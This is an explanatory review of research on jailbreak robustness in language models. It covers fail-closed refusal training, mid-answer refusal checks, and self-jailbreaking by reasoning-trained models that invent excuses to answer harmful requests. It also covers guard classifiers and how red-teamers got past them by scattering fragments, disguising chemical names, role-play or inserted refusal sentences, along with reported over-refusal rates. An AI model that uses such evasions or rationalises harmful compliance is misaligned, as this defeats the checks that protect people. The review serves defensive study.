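In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that refusal in current models fails open, like a lock that opens when the power fails, because suppressing one direction in the activations is often enough to stop it. When they removed a standard refusal direction from four open-weight models, the models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 92% of harmful requests. The lowest figure was for Gemma 2 9B, on which Joad and colleagues reported only 1.8% for a similar direction, so how researchers calculate and remove a direction evidently makes a large difference. Coalson and Hong also found that six kinds of jailbreak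 all lowered the model's activation along this direction in most cases, by up to 83%.

Their remedy is to train a model to refuse in several independent ways. Each round begins with a search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The researchers then remove this direction, together with all those from earlier rounds, from every layer and token position:

h ← h − QQᵀh

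Here h is an activation, and the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far. With a single column, this is the same operation as removing one refusal direction. The model trains on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals while these directions are removed, so it can reduce its loss only by learning another way to refuse. A second loss term, computed with nothing removed, keeps the model's predictions on 4,700 harmless requests close to those of the original model. The researchers repeat the procedure for ten rounds and keep the version that does best on a small validation set.

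They tested the method on five models with six attacks, three of which they optimised afresh against every defended model. The table compares it with latent adversarial training, an existing method that disturbs a model's activations in ways that encourage harmful answers and trains the model to refuse anyway. Attack success is the average over the six attacks, and the harmless prompts are 50 from XSTest, which are safe but sound dangerous:

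| Model | Attack success, original | Fail-closed | Latent adversarial | Harmless prompts refused, original | Fail-closed | Latent adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 28% | 54% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2% | 8% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 2% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 0% | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 6% | 4% | 14% |

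Across all models and attacks, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time after fail-closed training and 2.1% after latent adversarial training, a difference just short of statistical significance. The main advantage of fail-closed training is that it causes fewer refusals of harmless prompts, though this comparison somewhat favours it because its training data included 200 other prompts from XSTest. Over-refusal still rose by more than 20 points on two of the five models.

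The defence is still weak against some attacks. On Gemma 2 9B, an attack that scrambles the text of the request still worked 21.5% of the time. When an attacker could try 7,200 random variations of each request, the success rate was 14% on Llama 2 7B and 12% on Gemma 2 2B, down from 98% and 82% before training.

Measurements inside Llama 3 8B support the idea of redundancy, with some qualifications. Removing all ten of the directions found during training raised harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. In a version of the method that removed only the latest direction in each training round, removing all ten afterwards raised them to 97%. But only the first five directions became noticeably active when the finished model was given harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced refusal mechanisms that a single direction cannot describe. As they had hoped, jailbreaks weakened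 the five active directions unevenly and never suppressed them all. A search on the finished model found a new direction whose removal led to harmful answers 17% of the time, so the model's refusals still depended partly on a single direction.

Redundant ways of refusing at the start of a reply do not always protect the rest of it. When the researchers supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the defended version of Llama 3 8B continued harmfully in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases. The two Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B did so in at most 5.5%. The reason for this large difference is unclear, but Llama 3's new ways of refusing seem to operate mainly before the answer begins.

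### Asking again in the middle of an answer

Zhao and colleagues found that refusal depends partly on the fixed template tokens that mark where a reply begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) uses this finding by reinserting these tokens while the model is writing. The method checks the answer without changing the model's parameters, so it isn't a form of training, but it addresses the weakness that fail-closed training left in Llama 3.

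At regular intervals, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far, adds the template tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens, as if starting a new reply. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues its answer. A second version skips the extra writing and instead passes the model's activations at the template tokens to a linear probe, which the researchers trained on 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations.

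The inserted tokens matter because they seem to collect what the model represents about the preceding text. Zhang and colleagues compared activations at these tokens with activations at the last token the model had written. Immediately after the prompt, activations from harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the answer grew longer, the two groups separated at the inserted tokens but became harder to tell apart at the last written token. This is consistent with Chua and colleagues' finding that signs of harmfulness became strong again during a jailbroken reply. The answer reveals harm that the framing may have obscured in the request.

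To test the method, the researchers gave models the beginnings of harmful answers and counted how often they stopped. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, across four sets of requests:

| Defence | Harmful answers stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1% |
| Training on answers that turn into refusals | 47–61% |
| Inserted tokens, model writes on | 79–94% |
| Inserted tokens, probe | 99.7–100% |

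The second row shows the remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment, which becomes less reliable as the harmful text gets longer. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped in fewer than 25% of cases after 100 tokens, and the version without a probe raised this to more than 95%, even after 500 tokens. Because this version depends on the model's own refusals, it worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a DeepSeek reasoning model. The probe still worked on the DeepSeek model, which suggests that the model represented the harm but did not act on it.

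The probe also reduced the average success of four automated jailbreaks on Gemma 2 9B from over 50% to 2%. Further training of the model weakened the probe less than it weakened refusals. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful answers 100 tokens long, whereas 50 steps undid most of the benefit of Qi and colleagues' method.

False alarms were rare. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe flagged 0.4% of the XSTest prompts and at most 1.8% of the questions in each of seven ordinary benchmarks. These figures exclude the model's own refusals, and it already refused 14% of the XSTest prompts without the probe. An attack counted as failed if any check caught it, even though the model could produce some harmful text first.

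The attacks in these tests targeted the model's answers, not the check. An attacker who knew about the check could look for framings that keep the answer looking harmless at the inserted tokens, and the published results give little idea how hard that would be. The probe needs access to the model's activations, so the company running the model can use it but most of its customers can't. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the probe off.

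### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning may recognise a harmful request before it begins its reply. Qwen3-8B became safer when Ma and colleagues told it to assess the user's intent first, though it also refused more harmless requests. The same model became less safe when Wang and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode. Whether reasoning improves safety therefore depends on what the model concludes.

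*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports that further training can make chat models give harmful answers far more often. The study covered open-weight chat models that developers had trained further to reason about mathematics, science or code. On 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before the reasoning training. Afterward, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%. These rates include mildly harmful answers, because they count any answer that scored at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the increase is far too large for this low threshold to explain.

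In many of these cases, the model justified answering with assumptions that nothing in the request suggested. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model first wrote that this was a problem, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and went on to help. Others assumed that a question was hypothetical or for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. They used GPT-5 to identify the cases, and its labels agreed well with human labels on 250 examples.

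The excuses closely resemble the framings that users write to jailbreak a model, except that here the model itself supplies the context that makes a harmful answer seem normal. They can also jailbreak other models. One of the models studied, s1.1, had learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples. The link between these excuses and an acceptable answer must therefore have come from earlier training, as the hypothesis about learned associations would predict.

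The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the written reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal at some point. When asked directly whether the same requests were safe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

To find out what had changed, Yong and Bach calculated two directions in the activations of the chat model behind s1.1, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. At the end of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1's activations were already much further toward compliance than the chat model's. The excuses therefore cannot be the whole cause of its harmful answers, many of which came without an excuse. Yong and Bach also followed the response to a request for a white supremacist website sentence by sentence, and found that compliance rose and perceived harmfulness fell as the excuses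 accumulated. This is only one example, and their description of it is confusing because they call a change to less negative values a decrease.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the excuses matter. When the researchers added the direction for perceived harmfulness to the model's activations just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the answers became less harmful, and the model could return to refusing. The excuse seems to work at least partly by lowering the model's estimate of the harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that persuasive rewording by a user had a similar effect.

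Yong and Bach reduced the problem by adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data of s1.1's 7-billion-parameter version. The new model refused more than 95% of the requests on safety benchmarks and kept its ability to reason. The added data amounted to about one safety example for every twenty others, close to the share that Bianchi and colleagues had found sufficient for ordinary chat models. This result on plain requests doesn't show that the model would resist a user who supplies an excuse, such as being a security professional. That is a harder test because the excuse might be true.

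### Which link each method changes

These methods intervene at different points between the pretraining text and the harmful answer. Filtering removes harmful content from the pretraining text, so a framing can elicit that content only if the prompt supplies it. Consistency training weakens the framing's influence on the answer, and steering along the Assistant Axis does the same while the model is running. Fail-closed training and HARC make it harder for a framing to stop the model from refusing a request it recognises as harmful, while training on closely matched harmless requests makes refusal depend less on surface cues. Safety reasoning affects how the model interprets the request, and Any-Depth Alignment gives the model another chance to refuse after it has begun to answer.

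Only filtering the pretraining data prevents a model from learning something in the first place, and it has worked for specialised facts but not for the association between a story and the things people do in stories. The other methods leave that association in place and try to keep it from determining the model's answer. A new framing may therefore still jailbreak the model if it triggers the same association in a way the training did not cover.

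## Can a separate classifier catch what the model's own refusals miss?

A story or a role changes which reply a model is likely to write, but a harmful reply contains the same information whatever led to it. If a model writes a film scene that explains how to make a nerve agent, a guard classifier can still detect the explanation. This classifier can be a separate model or a probe on the main model's activations. It only has to decide whether to block an exchange, not be helpful or continue the scene, so the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described in chat models should affect it much less.

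The simplest guard is a keyword filter, which blocks any text containing a word on a list. If "kill" is on the list, the filter would block a question about killing a Python process but miss a dangerous question that used other words. An input classifier is a trained model that checks the user's prompt. It can recognise a paraphrase, but it has to predict the answer's content from the prompt, and the framing is part of the text it checks. An output classifier checks only the answer, so a fictional scene in the prompt can't influence it directly, but it may not be able to interpret an answer written in a code that the prompt set up. An exchange classifier checks both the prompt and the answer, which helps it interpret the code but also exposes it to the framing.

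### Training a classifier from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used an input classifier and an output classifier to protect Anthropic's Claude models. They focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of requests in a domain. They considered these far more dangerous than a single leaked answer, because someone without training would need many accurate answers to make a chemical or biological weapon.

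Their training data start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful but not harmless writes requests for each category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers vary these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of existing jailbreak techniques and have it write new attacks, including long prompts and conversations. They add harmless material to reduce false alarms.

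This directly addresses mismatched generalisation, because the developer covers many framings of the same content. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a category to the list and generate more data. The classifier may still miss a framing that none of these steps produced.

The output classifier has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. For each training answer, Sharma and colleagues minimise

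λ × (next-token loss) − Σₖ log P(correct label | first k tokens)

The label marks whether the complete answer is harmful, and the sum runs over every token position k, so the classifier learns to predict after each token whether the finished answer will be harmful. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps it good at predicting text, which helps prevent overfitting. In one version, P at each position comes from the highest harmfulness score so far. This matches the system in use, which stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold and cannot reverse that decision. The researchers found that this version performed better.

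### Robustness and cost in the first version

To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to look for a universal jailbreak, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Participants had to get answers to ten requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent at least 3,000 hours on this, and probably closer to 4,700. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six in about as much detail as an unguarded model.

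One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the software had been sending participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented this, because the rest of the system didn't act on the flag in time.

The early version also refused much more often than later ones. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. In an automated test, which Kumari says used 10,000 prompts, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Different classifiers had withstood the 3,000 hours of attacks, so the paper doesn't show that one system was that robust while adding so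 few refusals and so little computation. All these results come from Anthropic, which sells the model.

### Judging an answer in its context

Anthropic's researchers later found two kinds of attack that get past an input classifier combined with an output classifier (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). One scatters pieces of the request through a longer harmless text, so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it. The other gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving chemicals innocent names, so that the output classifier doesn't flag it.

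These disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. The gap between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

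The researchers replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first and then the answer in batches of tokens, always with the prompt as context. They didn't need a new kind of training, because the existing input classifier worked well when they also gave it the answer. Scattered fragments are often easier to recognise once the model starts putting them together, and a substitute name is easier to interpret alongside the instruction that introduced it.

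Red-teamers then attacked both systems using eight target requests. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight requests at this level of detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

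The counts are too small to measure the improvement precisely. If both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference. How the attacks work is therefore as much a reason to judge answers in context as the measured rates are.

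### A cascade and a probe

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older system because it used a larger model to judge the answers. To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. This first stage checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to the second stage, which is the only one that can block an answer. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

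If the second classifier costs one unit per exchange and the first costs a third of that, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for about 77% of this, matching the share the researchers report. The cascade, other efficiency improvements and newer models together reduced the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

An attacker can also escape a cascade at either stage, since the second stage never receives what the first misses. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 90% of those, the system blocks 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their collected attacks. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers as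 detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

To make the first stage cheaper still, the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. The probe uses activations that the main model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. For the token at position t, it calculates a score wᵀhₜ + b, where h holds the activations and training sets w and b. A sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers average the scores over a window of M tokens:

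z̄ₜ = (1/M) · Σₖ (wᵀhₜ₋ₖ + b), with k from 0 to M − 1

Suppose M is 10, one token scores 8 and the other nine score −2. The first token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is −1, which gives about 27%, so one odd token is not enough to make a whole answer count as harmful. Training also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the verdict, so the probe can treat an answer as harmless at first, until later text makes it harmful.

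In the final system, the probe screens everything, and the second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, this combination did better than either alone, which suggests that the activations contain information that a classifier can't easily get from the text. This fits earlier evidence that models often represent an answer as harmful but still write it. The final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight requests in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

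These are again Anthropic's own results. A fixed set of jailbreaks is also a weak test of the probe, because an attacker who adapts to it may find prompts that keep the activations looking harmless. According to Kumari, OpenAI is also developing similar classifiers, which monitor a model's activations as it writes and can interrupt a reply or block its use of tools.

### Who bears the false alarms

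Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million. By comparison, the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues caused about 3,800 extra refusals per million. Some of the 500 may have been real attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless exchanges flagged could be lower than 0.05%. But if fewer than 250 exchanges per million are such attempts, most of the flags must be false alarms.

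An average over all traffic also hides who is wrongly blocked. Few people who ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet will trigger a classifier for biological weapons, but a virologist might do so regularly. *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, a Digital Trends summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't say whether a classifier or the model's own refusals caused the problem. In either case, a rate measured only among biologists would be more informative than the overall average.

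### Guards learn shortcuts too

Guard classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they can rely on surface features just as the main model does. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a likely shortcut in two widely used training datasets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful", and in GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". The imbalance probably arises because people who make such datasets often use safety-trained models to write the safe responses and models without safety training to write the harmful ones. A guard trained on this data could learn that anything containing a refusal is safe.

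To test this, Feng and colleagues took answers that people had labelled harmful and inserted a sentence of refusal, without changing the prompt or any other word of the answer. They tried three such sentences. As a control, they inserted sentences that did not refuse, including one about the capital of France. These are the results for 282 harmful answers with the sentence at the beginning:

| Guard | Harmful answers caught originally | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by a control sentence |
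|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The last two columns count an answer if any of the three refusal sentences changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful. They are shares of all harmful answers, including those the guard missed from the start. WildGuard therefore reversed more than half of its correct verdicts, and a single refusal sentence was enough to do this. In the worst of the other settings, which varied the sentence's position and the set of answers, the share reached 59.4%.

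More complete refusals had a stronger effect. A bare "I cannot" changed WildGuard's verdict on 4.6% of the harmful answers, while a full sentence beginning with those words changed it on 21.4%. Qi and colleagues found that longer refusal openings made base models less likely to write something harmful, but in this test the harmful text was already fixed, so only the guard's judgement could change.

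WildGuard and GuardReasoner were trained on the two unbalanced datasets. The Nemotron guards were trained on data that included 5,200 extra safe responses, many of which explained the danger or offered other help instead of simply refusing. This difference is consistent with the shortcut coming from the training data, but the guards differ in other ways, and nobody retrained the same guard on both kinds of data. The shortcut also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not published their training data.

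Smaller guards were usually more vulnerable. In the three families that Feng and colleagues could compare, the smaller version's average failure rate was six to seven points higher than the larger one's. This could be a problem for any cascade in which a small model decides what the larger one receives. Feng and colleagues did not test Anthropic's classifiers, though, and Sharma and colleagues may have prevented the same imbalance by removing accidental refusals from their generated data. Also, if a classifier checks an answer as it appears and stops it at the harmful part, a refusal added at the end would make no difference.

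The shortcut was fairly easy to weaken. Feng and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads and neurons that contributed to it and suppressed them without retraining the guard. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards could still recognise real refusals about as well as before, and the change also helped against refusals in positions the researchers had not used to find the components. But it fixes one known shortcut, and someone has to discover each new one before they can look for its components.

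### How well do current safeguards hold?

Outside tests usually measure a whole product, so they can't show whether a classifier or the model's own refusal stopped an attack. FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks per model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the successful attacks used building blocks that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

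Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Fable 5, and Fable 5's result is what we would expect if classifiers help. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 98% to 100% of attempts, and a public jailbreak for its predecessor worked unchanged. But the two models differ in training as well as classifiers, so a cleaner test would be to attack the same model with its classifiers on and off.

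More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The attempts include both single messages and conversations. These are the results for three models from November 2026, with the number of independent attempts that would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success:

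| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance (chemical / biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 / 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 / 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 / 11 |

The last column is only a rough guide to what the percentages mean, because real attempts are not independent. It does agree with the tracker's finding, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. In a public red-teaming competition that Gray Swan ran in the second half of November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia.

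A test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had a much worse result. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that investigators asked the spring 2026 consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to help plan a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused at first. The investigators then used familiar methods, such as role-play, encoded requests and gradual escalation, and in under 12 hours each chatbot produced a plan that the GAO considered viable. The GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

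This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because the GAO needed only one plan per chatbot, while FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks. The GAO's chatbots were also older, and FAR.AI's tests covered explosives but not physical attacks on the electrical grid. A classifier can be very effective in the domain it covers and do nothing outside it. The published constitutions of Anthropic's classifiers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so there is no particular reason to expect those classifiers to stop a plan for attacking a substation. Anthropic's July 2026 post on Fable 5 likewise lists cyber harms that its classifiers are not designed to prevent.

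### Rating what a jailbreak makes possible

These tests disagree partly because they count different things as a failure, and the companies may not accept either count. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that AI developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in November 2026, is meant as a common standard for different developers. Tom's Hardware describes the lowest and highest value of each of its four scores:

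| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | Makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
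| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how low or high the overall rating can go. A disguise that reduced a model's ability as much as the ones Cunningham and colleagues tested might therefore get a lower rating than one that didn't reduce it, even if both got past the classifier every time.

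Capability gain also depends on what else is available. SecurityBrief UK gives an example from Anthropic's earlier draft scale, which Tom's Hardware calls strikingly similar to the Forum's. Using a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have been a major gain before the flaw became public in 2021. It would now count as no gain, because ordinary scanners can find the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall even if nobody has repaired the safeguard.

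The scale would rate the products of the Forum's own members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Forum is taking comments on the first version until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. The scale so far covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks, not those for chemical and biological weapons, which are the main target of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.
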